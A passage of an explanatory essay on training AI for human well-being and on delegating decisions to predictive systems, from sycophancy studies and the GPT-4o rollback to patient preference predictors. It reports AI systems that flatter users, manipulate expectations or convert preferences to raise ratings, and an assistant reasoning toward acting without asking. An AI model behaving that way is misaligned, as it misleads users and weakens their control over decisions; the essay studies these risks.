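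Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose each version has a 2 per cent chance of a bug that adds 10 points to the score without improving well-being. If the company tests 100 versions, the chance that at least one has the bug is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If any do, the company will almost certainly choose one of them, and its users will be little better off than with an average version. This becomes more likely as the company tests more versions.

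### When the system can change the answer

In those examples, the errors existed before anyone chose. An AI system that learns from its scores can also create errors, because it keeps doing whatever raises the score. Helping a lonely man make friends might raise his ratings by a point after six months, while asking him for a rating straight after a compliment might raise them as much the same afternoon. If both gains count equally, training will favour the compliment because it works sooner.

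A system could also improve its score by changing people's expectations. In the equation that Rutledge and colleagues fitted to momentary happiness, a good result lifts mood more when it is a surprise. An assistant that told the woman her new commute would take ninety minutes could make her cheerful when it took sixty. Her cheerfulness would be real, so a hedonist would count it as a gain, at least if it outweighed her gloom beforehand. But she would have decided using false information, and according to a desire theory she might well be worse off.

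Preferences are the hardest case, because changing them also changes the standard by which the person judges the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a man, Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob rates the first such recommendation at −100 but, once converted, rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system breaks even after two recommendations and is 800 points ahead after ten. A system that maximises Bob's ratings over more than two steps will therefore convert him against his original wishes.

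Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first. If the second set allows a higher long-run average score, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, clickbait raises today's clicks but destroys users' trust, and a system that plans only for today has an incentive to show it because it doesn't count the lost trust.

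They then compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences the system should serve. The table lists five of them, with the main difficulty of each.

| Preferences the system serves | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It converts Bob, because he will soon approve |
| Those the person ends up with | It ignores Bob's original objection completely |
| Those the person starts with | It can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
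| Those the person would have had without the system | It can't help anyone to improve on them |
| All the person's possible preferences, acting only if none of them favours inaction | It often can't do anything |

The third rule can go wrong, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he became.

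The woman considering a first child faced a similar problem. Pettigrew proposes giving weight to her later self, but an AI system that did this would have a reason to make that later self easy to please. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule will work everywhere, but point out that people help one another acceptably without one. For example, a good teacher changes what her pupils enjoy, and few of them object.

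A system that changes people can also affect their ability to notice the change and object to it. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotions draw our attention to what matters to us. If months of conversation with a chatbot have left someone indifferent to her old friends, she may no longer feel the pang that would have made her notice something was wrong. This is an argument about what could happen, and the paper doesn't measure how often it does. But if people learn what they value partly from what they feel, their present feelings are a poor check on a system that has been shaping those feelings.

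### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots provide a real example of a signal from users going wrong. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, rating the model's responses and adjusting it to produce more like those rated highly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and found that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

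OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why GPT-4o became more sycophantic. Engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

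Before the release, a small number of users tried the update, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Several changes were made at once, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data. That data also recorded whether users liked an answer rather than how well their lives were going. Still, the episode shows that a model can get worse in ways its developers care about while its users seem pleased.

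### What flattery does at first

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that they endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did, so the problem was not confined to one update. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

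In one of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot or one adjusted not to be sycophantic. Those who had talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

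The experiment measured intentions straight after the conversation, so some people may still have apologised the next day. Cheng and colleagues also chose fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. But the result explains how training on users' approval could produce a chatbot that flatters them. If the woman told such a chatbot that she was leaning towards the new job, it would probably praise her ambition, and she would probably give the reply a thumbs-up, whether or not the job would suit her.

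### What happens over weeks and months

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment on the effects of repeated flattery, with 1,364 American adults. Some discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while others had no assigned chatbot. Comparing the sycophantic version with the neutral one separates the effect of agreement from the effect of being challenged.

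| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral one |
|---|---|
| How people felt after each session | Better |
| General affective well-being | No clear difference |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |

A company that optimised mood after each session would choose the sycophantic chatbot, while one that optimised social satisfaction would choose the neutral version. A company that optimised general mood would have no reason to prefer either. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

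The fall in social satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to treat that measure as exploratory, so the finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it. They also chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which may have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. As Ruan and colleagues point out, the main comparison is with a neutral chatbot, so the result doesn't show that people would be better off with no chatbot.

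It is also unclear whether people's friendships got worse. The participants spent as much time with others as before and felt about as well understood by them. With the neutral chatbot, people felt better understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in satisfaction. Perhaps the chatbot raised people's standards, so that the same friend seemed a little less attentive. A hedonist might not mind, since general mood did not fall. Someone who counts friendship as a good in itself would want to know whether people later neglected their friends, and three weeks is too short to tell.

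*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period, following users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, which the paper links to less interaction with other people. But the participants chose to use the service themselves, and people who are becoming lonelier may use it more. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, only 439 answered the second, about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction for those who dropped out, but it relies on assumptions about why they did.

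Some people may gain in the long run. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite studies in which AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had a moderate social life. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist who had just finished her reports early would probably have rated the system highly, and such ratings, however many were collected, would not have measured her loss of expertise.

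### What developers and benchmarks aim for

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, argue that developers should train models with long-term well-being in mind, because people's immediate preferences are a poor guide to it. Their paper is research and does not represent company policy.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it wants ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model whose behaviour seemed wrong, even if users in trials liked it. In August 2025 it added that it cares less about how long people spend using its products than about whether they do what they came to do. It also pays attention to whether they come back, which is a risky measure of success if flattery also brings people back. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic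 wrote that Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

None of these statements commits a company to a particular measure of well-being. That leaves room for judgement, which OpenAI's expert testers supplied and its user trials did not, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the companies are succeeding.

Flourishing benchmarks are meant to give outsiders something they can check. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests a model with 1,229 questions across seven areas, including character, relationships, and happiness and life satisfaction. Some questions have correct answers. For the others, several language models score the response, each instructed to act as an expert in one area. They can also score a response on areas other than the question's own, so financial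 advice may lose marks if it ignores the person's character or sense of purpose.

The benchmark score measures the quality of a model's answers, not what happens to the people who receive them. A model could score well for excellent advice about friendship even if the user stayed home talking to it instead of seeing friends. The benchmark cites research in which a language model agreed with human judges more often than the humans agreed with each other. But a company that trained its models to score well would still be optimising for the judges' opinions, and could end up with answers that only sound wise.

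Any benchmark of this kind also has to assume some account of a good life. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) makes its assumption explicit. An atheist and a Christian might agree that a reply about grief was kind but disagree about whether it should have mentioned God. Averaging their scores would not settle that disagreement.

### Better than clicks?

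A company that rejects every measure of well-being as flawed will still optimise something, and it may well be clicks. The selection calculation can be used to compare clicks with the rejected measures. Under the same normal assumptions, choosing the version that scores highest out of 100 on a measure improves well-being by about 2.5 × r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between that measure and well-being.

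| Measure | Correlation with well-being | Real gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy well-being survey | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Clicks, if weakly related to well-being | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clicks, if people click on what upsets them | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The survey in the first row has as much error as the one in the earlier example. The correlations for clicks are invented, but they show why precision isn't enough. A site that optimises for clicks can make its users worse off even if it counts them almost perfectly, while optimising for survey results can help users a lot even if the survey has a lot of random error.

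This defence works best when the system can't influence the measure. Once it can, a survey is as open to manipulation as a click, and possibly more dangerous, because a rising score looks like proof that people are thriving. Ruan and colleagues suggest using flourishing measures partly as a warning, since a fall might reveal a problem before anything disastrous happens. For example, a company could train its chatbot on one set of signals and, six months later, have independent researchers survey a random sample of users and a comparison group who had kept the old version. They could ask about sleep, friendships and money as well as mood, and check some of the answers against records or friends' reports. If the training score had risen and the survey results had fallen, the company would know the score was misleading. This check would work only while the survey stayed out of training and engineers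 didn't keep adjusting the chatbot until the survey looked good, since that would optimise the survey as well.

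## Which decisions could a person reasonably hand to a predictive system?

A company could use an independent survey to find out whether its chatbot is helping people, but each user still has to decide how far to rely on it. The woman with the job offer, for example, might consult a system trained on data from thousands of commuters. It could inform her by estimating how such a move usually affects people's life satisfaction. It could recommend that she turn the job down. Or, if she has given it permission to act for her, it could decide for her and email the refusal without checking with her first.

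How much a person delegates to the system matters most when they can't check the result, as with patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

### A patient who cannot speak

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and receives food and water through a tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

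In many countries, relatives and doctors are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that other people should carry out that decision. A predictive system can help only with the factual question.

Relatives are often wrong about which treatments a patient would want. Researchers can't check predictions about patients who can no longer speak, so they give patients who can an imaginary scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask which treatments they would want. They then ask a relative to predict the answers. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The surrogates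 were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed their wishes with them.

Even 68 per cent may be flattering, because surrogates can score well when nearly all patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* corrects for this with a statistic called kappa:

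kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In one scenario, 97.5 per cent of patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug, and surrogates predicted "yes" equally often. Random answers in those proportions would agree in 95.1 per cent of cases (0.975² + 0.025²). Surrogates and patients actually agreed in 96 per cent, which gives a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In another scenario, kappa was −0.02.

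### Predicting what a patient would want

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a model that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4, a language model with extra training on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. The two models could disagree about S. if surveys indicated that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding but her own writing suggested that she would want it.

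Earp's group had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026, but other researchers have tested simpler systems. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the person's own partner, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. This is only slightly above the 68 per cent in the 2006 review, but the comparison with partners is fairer because the review covered other people and treatments.

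Language models have had mixed results in predicting the choices of simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simulated cancer patient's answers to 28 choices between treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a later study of choices between donated kidneys, accuracy reached 80 per cent after only five earlier choices. A statistical model of real patients generated the answers in both studies, and real people may choose less consistently than simulated ones.

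*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models a person's earlier decisions about who should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 or so examples was right 82 per cent of the time, so the examples evidently contained predictive information that the language models failed to use. Newer language models may do better.

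### Three degrees of delegation for S

Suppose a system that is right 70 per cent of the time predicts that S would refuse tube feeding. Her husband agrees, but her parents don't. If her husband and her parents are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, their opinions cancel out, so the chance that S would refuse remains 70 per cent.

A system that only informs would give the family this figure and the evidence for it. They would still have to decide whether 70 per cent is enough. Nobody can undo S's death, so they might consider it three times as bad to let her die against her wishes as to keep her alive against them. On that view they should stop the feeding only if

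chance she would refuse > 3 × chance she would want it

which requires a chance above 75 per cent. At 70 per cent they would continue. If the system were right 85 per cent of the time, a level that Earp's group thinks might be possible, they would stop. The 70 comes from data, but the 3 is a moral judgment, and another family could reasonably choose a different number.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks AI should inform decisions in an even more limited way, and proposes a search tool that would show S's family her own statements word for word. If S once wrote about life support, her family should read what she wrote and see when and to whom she wrote it, because training a model on it removes that context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fall back on what people in general tend to say, possibly in a convincing imitation of her voice.

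This seems right for explicit statements, but it works less well when the evidence is a pattern across many choices, none of which is decisive alone. The neural network found such a pattern in people's decisions about kidneys, but its examples closely resembled the cases it had to predict. S's emails might contain nothing so similar to her present situation.

If the system also recommended that the family stop the feeding, its designers would have to build in a number like the 3, whether or not the family could see it. Critics also fear that distressed relatives would find a recommendation hard to resist, or would feel they had to prove it wrong. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that relatives who disagree with doctors already have to give reasons, and that a disagreement might reveal that a relative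 has been arguing from his own needs instead of the patient's wishes. They add that a family could choose not to consider the prediction. Ignoring a prediction is much easier, however, before the family has seen it.

Hubbard and Greenblum, cited by Earp and colleagues, argue that a predictor should decide in place of the family if it is more accurate and less biased, but Earp and colleagues want relatives and doctors to remain responsible. Most relatives would probably agree. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made.

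Patients may be less attached to their relatives' authority. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. If S had asked in advance for the system's prediction to settle the matter, following it would respect her choice. But she didn't, and a prediction from a system that is wrong three times in ten is a poor reason to exclude everyone who knew her.

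A system that decides for thousands of patients can repeat the same error across many of them. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on these records could treat a patient's fear of neglect as a wish for every possible treatment.

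### What she would want or how she would feel

A system that predicts what a patient would choose may give a different answer from one that predicts how well the patient would feel. A man who says he would rather die than live on dialysis may be overestimating how miserable it would make him, as healthy people seem to do. If so, a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) trained on his emails would correctly predict that he would refuse dialysis, but its prediction would reflect the same error.

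*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. The five people who told interviewers that they wouldn't use a predictor gave a similar reason. They had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so they didn't need a prediction of the patient's choice.

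Earp and colleagues accept a point from the philosopher Ben Schwan that a P4 should reflect the patient's deeper values rather than whatever she would actually have said. If a woman refused injections only because needles terrified her, doctors need not withhold an intravenous drug now that she is unconscious. The same reasoning applies to choices based on bad forecasts. If the man mainly wants to avoid misery, evidence that most dialysis patients aren't miserable is a reason to think he would accept treatment if he knew the facts. But if he objects to depending on a machine however cheerful he might be, that evidence is irrelevant, and nobody has the right to overrule him because a system predicts he would feel fine.

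The patient's informed preferences should therefore govern, with predicted well-being as part of the information. Well-being should decide only when nobody can tell what the patient valued, which is also when doctors traditionally turn to best interests. This is difficult in practice because people's values change. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways, so old emails may show what a patient used to want rather than what they want now.

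A forecast of S's feelings doesn't help decide whether to continue feeding her. If her diagnosis is right, she will feel nothing either way, so a hedonist who considers only her future has no reason to prefer either option. The things she cared about can still count, such as a religious duty to preserve life or a wish that her parents not spend years at her bedside.

### When people accept a machine's advice

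People don't always follow the more accurate adviser. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to stake a reward on an algorithm's predictions or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

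*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show the opposite. In six experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even when forecasting how popular songs would be or how attracted two people would be to each other. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than other people did, and this made them less accurate.

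The two sets of results are compatible, because people may prefer an algorithm to a stranger before they have seen it make mistakes, then abandon it once it fails or its estimate conflicts with their own judgment. The woman with the job offer might therefore trust a system's estimate until it differed from her own forecast, which is when she would most need to consider it.

The kind of decision matters too. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people were reluctant to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the medical data and found that people preferred a human to an AI only when the two had performed equally well, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

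In experiments published in 2022, Chiara Longoni and Luca Cian found a similar divide in shopping. People favoured AI recommendations when they cared about practical qualities, such as how well a product works, and human recommendations when they cared about pleasure. Trust in a source of advice isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy, since recommender systems have predicted people's taste in jokes better than their friends could. With language models, the greater danger may be too much trust, because people trusted a chatbot more when it flattered them.

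### Who should have the last word?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is hopeful about what he calls choice engines, AI systems that help people choose by supplying information and correcting for biases. A shopper might buy a fridge because it is £100 cheaper, overlooking that it costs £30 a year more to run. An engine that pointed this out would save her £200 over ten years. It could also correct for a tendency to care too little about the future.

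One objection is that an engine that corrects people's choices is paternalistic, because it may replace their aims with its designers'. Sunstein replies that people can remain free to reject the advice, though he also warns that self-interested designers could use such engines to exploit people. His reply is adequate for the person buying a fridge, who wants to save money. It is less adequate for the medical students who gave prestige more weight in their choices than in their forecasts of happiness, because they may not have been making a mistake.

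Even if a predictive system had exactly the right aims, a person might lose something by letting it choose. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that choices can be worth making for reasons other than their results. A man's anniversary present to his wife expresses his feelings for her partly because he chose it, and a better present chosen by an algorithm might mean less. Being allowed to choose can also show that others regard a person as competent to run her own life. People seem willing to pay for control. In a 2014 experiment by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, participants gave up an estimated 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to bet on their own quiz answers instead of a partner's.

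But this value varies from choice to choice. Few people express themselves through their route to the dentist, and leaving such choices to a system gives them more time for the ones that matter to them. Handing over a decision can also be a person's own considered choice, provided that she can take the decision back.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building deference into machines by having them aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. Suppose an assistant could accept the new job on the woman's behalf. It calculates a 60 per cent chance that the job would be worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of −10, while leaving things as they are is worth 0. Accepting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant asks first and she always knows what is best for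 her, she will stop it in the bad case, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the job would suit her, the value of asking falls to 6 − 10e. That is still better than acting alone as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. But if the assistant becomes 95 per cent sure that the job would suit her, acting alone is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10e, so asking is better only if she is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The research on affective forecasting could therefore be used to argue against consulting her.

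Designers could avoid this by always requiring her consent, whatever the result of the calculation. They could also point out that she can be wrong about how she will feel without being wrong about what she wants. Neither answer helps S, because nobody can ask her. In her case, a system that accounted for its own uncertainty would favour continuing the feeding for a while so that her family could look for more evidence.

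*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to making preferences the target of AI alignment at all. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, and that some values don't fit on a single scale. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected could agree on these standards.

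*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) gives some support to the idea that people work out their preferences as they make decisions. Fifteen people used five imaginary scenarios to train an AI agent to make medical decisions for them, and nine changed at least one of their stated preferences in the process. One said that the scenarios, unlike a multiple-choice form, showed how "minute nuances" could change a decision.

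A defender of preferences can reply that people also disagree about what makes a good assistant, and that any agreement they reach will reflect their preferences. For most everyday choices, a good assistant would do what the user wants anyway. The proposal makes more difference in medicine, where a good doctor follows a patient's wishes within limits, tells him things he didn't ask about, and doesn't try to maximise how pleased the patient is when he leaves.

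### Four features of a decision

How much a person can reasonably delegate depends on the decision as well as the system. If she makes a choice repeatedly, the system can learn her tastes and she can learn how far to trust it. If she can reverse the choice, mistakes do less harm. She also needs feedback, which repetition doesn't guarantee, since someone can pay into a pension every month for decades before finding out whether it was a good one. And if she is choosing mainly for how the result will make her feel, a forecast of her feelings gives her most of what she needs to decide.

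| Decision | Repeated? | Reversible? | Feedback | Are feelings the point? | Reasonable role for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's film | Yes | Yes | Within hours | Mostly | Decide |
| Route to work | Yes | Yes | Within the hour | Hardly | Decide |
| Pension fund | Rarely | Partly | After decades | No | Recommend |
| New job | Rarely | Partly | After months | Partly | Inform |
| First child | Only once | No | After years | Partly | Inform |
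| Stopping S's feeding | Only once | No | Never | No | Inform |

Delegation can be reasonable even when feedback is slow, as with the pension. The woman can state her aim, a certain income at 67, and an adviser can check a fund's record and charges against it. What she wants from a job is harder to state briefly, so a system can do little more than inform her decision about one.

To recommend whether a woman should have a first child, a system would have to weigh her present preferences against those she would have as a parent. Data about other parents cannot determine how much weight each should get.

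The choice of film for any one evening is the safest decision to hand over. But a system that chooses every film for ten years can shape what she enjoys, and she can't reverse that by switching off the television. She would be wise to choose some films herself, if only to find out whether she still likes things the system never suggests.

People can sometimes change the features of a decision in advance. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest, according to Earp and colleagues, that a P4 could draft a patient's advance directive while she can still correct it. At 25, S could have crossed out a prediction that she would refuse tube feeding. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project, in Singapore, is developing a "patient co-pilot" that uses people's answers to scenarios to learn how they weigh a longer life against comfort, independence and being a burden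 on others.
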